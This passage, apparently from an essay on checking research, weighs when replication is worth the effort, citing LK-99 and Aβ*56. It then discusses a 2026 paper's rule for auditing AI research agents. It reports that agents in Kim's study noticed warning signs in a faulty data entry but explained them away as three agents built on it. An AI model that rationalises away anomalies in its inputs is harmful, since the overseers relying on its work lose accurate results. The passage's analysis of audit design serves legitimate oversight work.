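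Surprising results are more likely to be false, but other scientists usually test them without being asked, as they did with LK-99. An extra check adds more when a result is widely used and close to what people expect. Several laboratories looked for Aβ∗56 and failed to find it, but most did not publish. One early published replication attempt would have taken about as much work as one of those searches and might have made the others unnecessary.

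*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sets a sensible rule for auditing research agents. Auditors should look over every task, but rerun a number only if it is suspicious, they cannot settle it by inspection, and reproducing it takes few resources. The rule's weakness is that it relies on suspicion, and Kim's agents saw the warning signs but explained them away. An auditor who also counted how many later steps used each input would have had a reason to examine the faulty entry once three agents were building on it. Comparing the entry with the published crystal structure would have revealed the missing ions.
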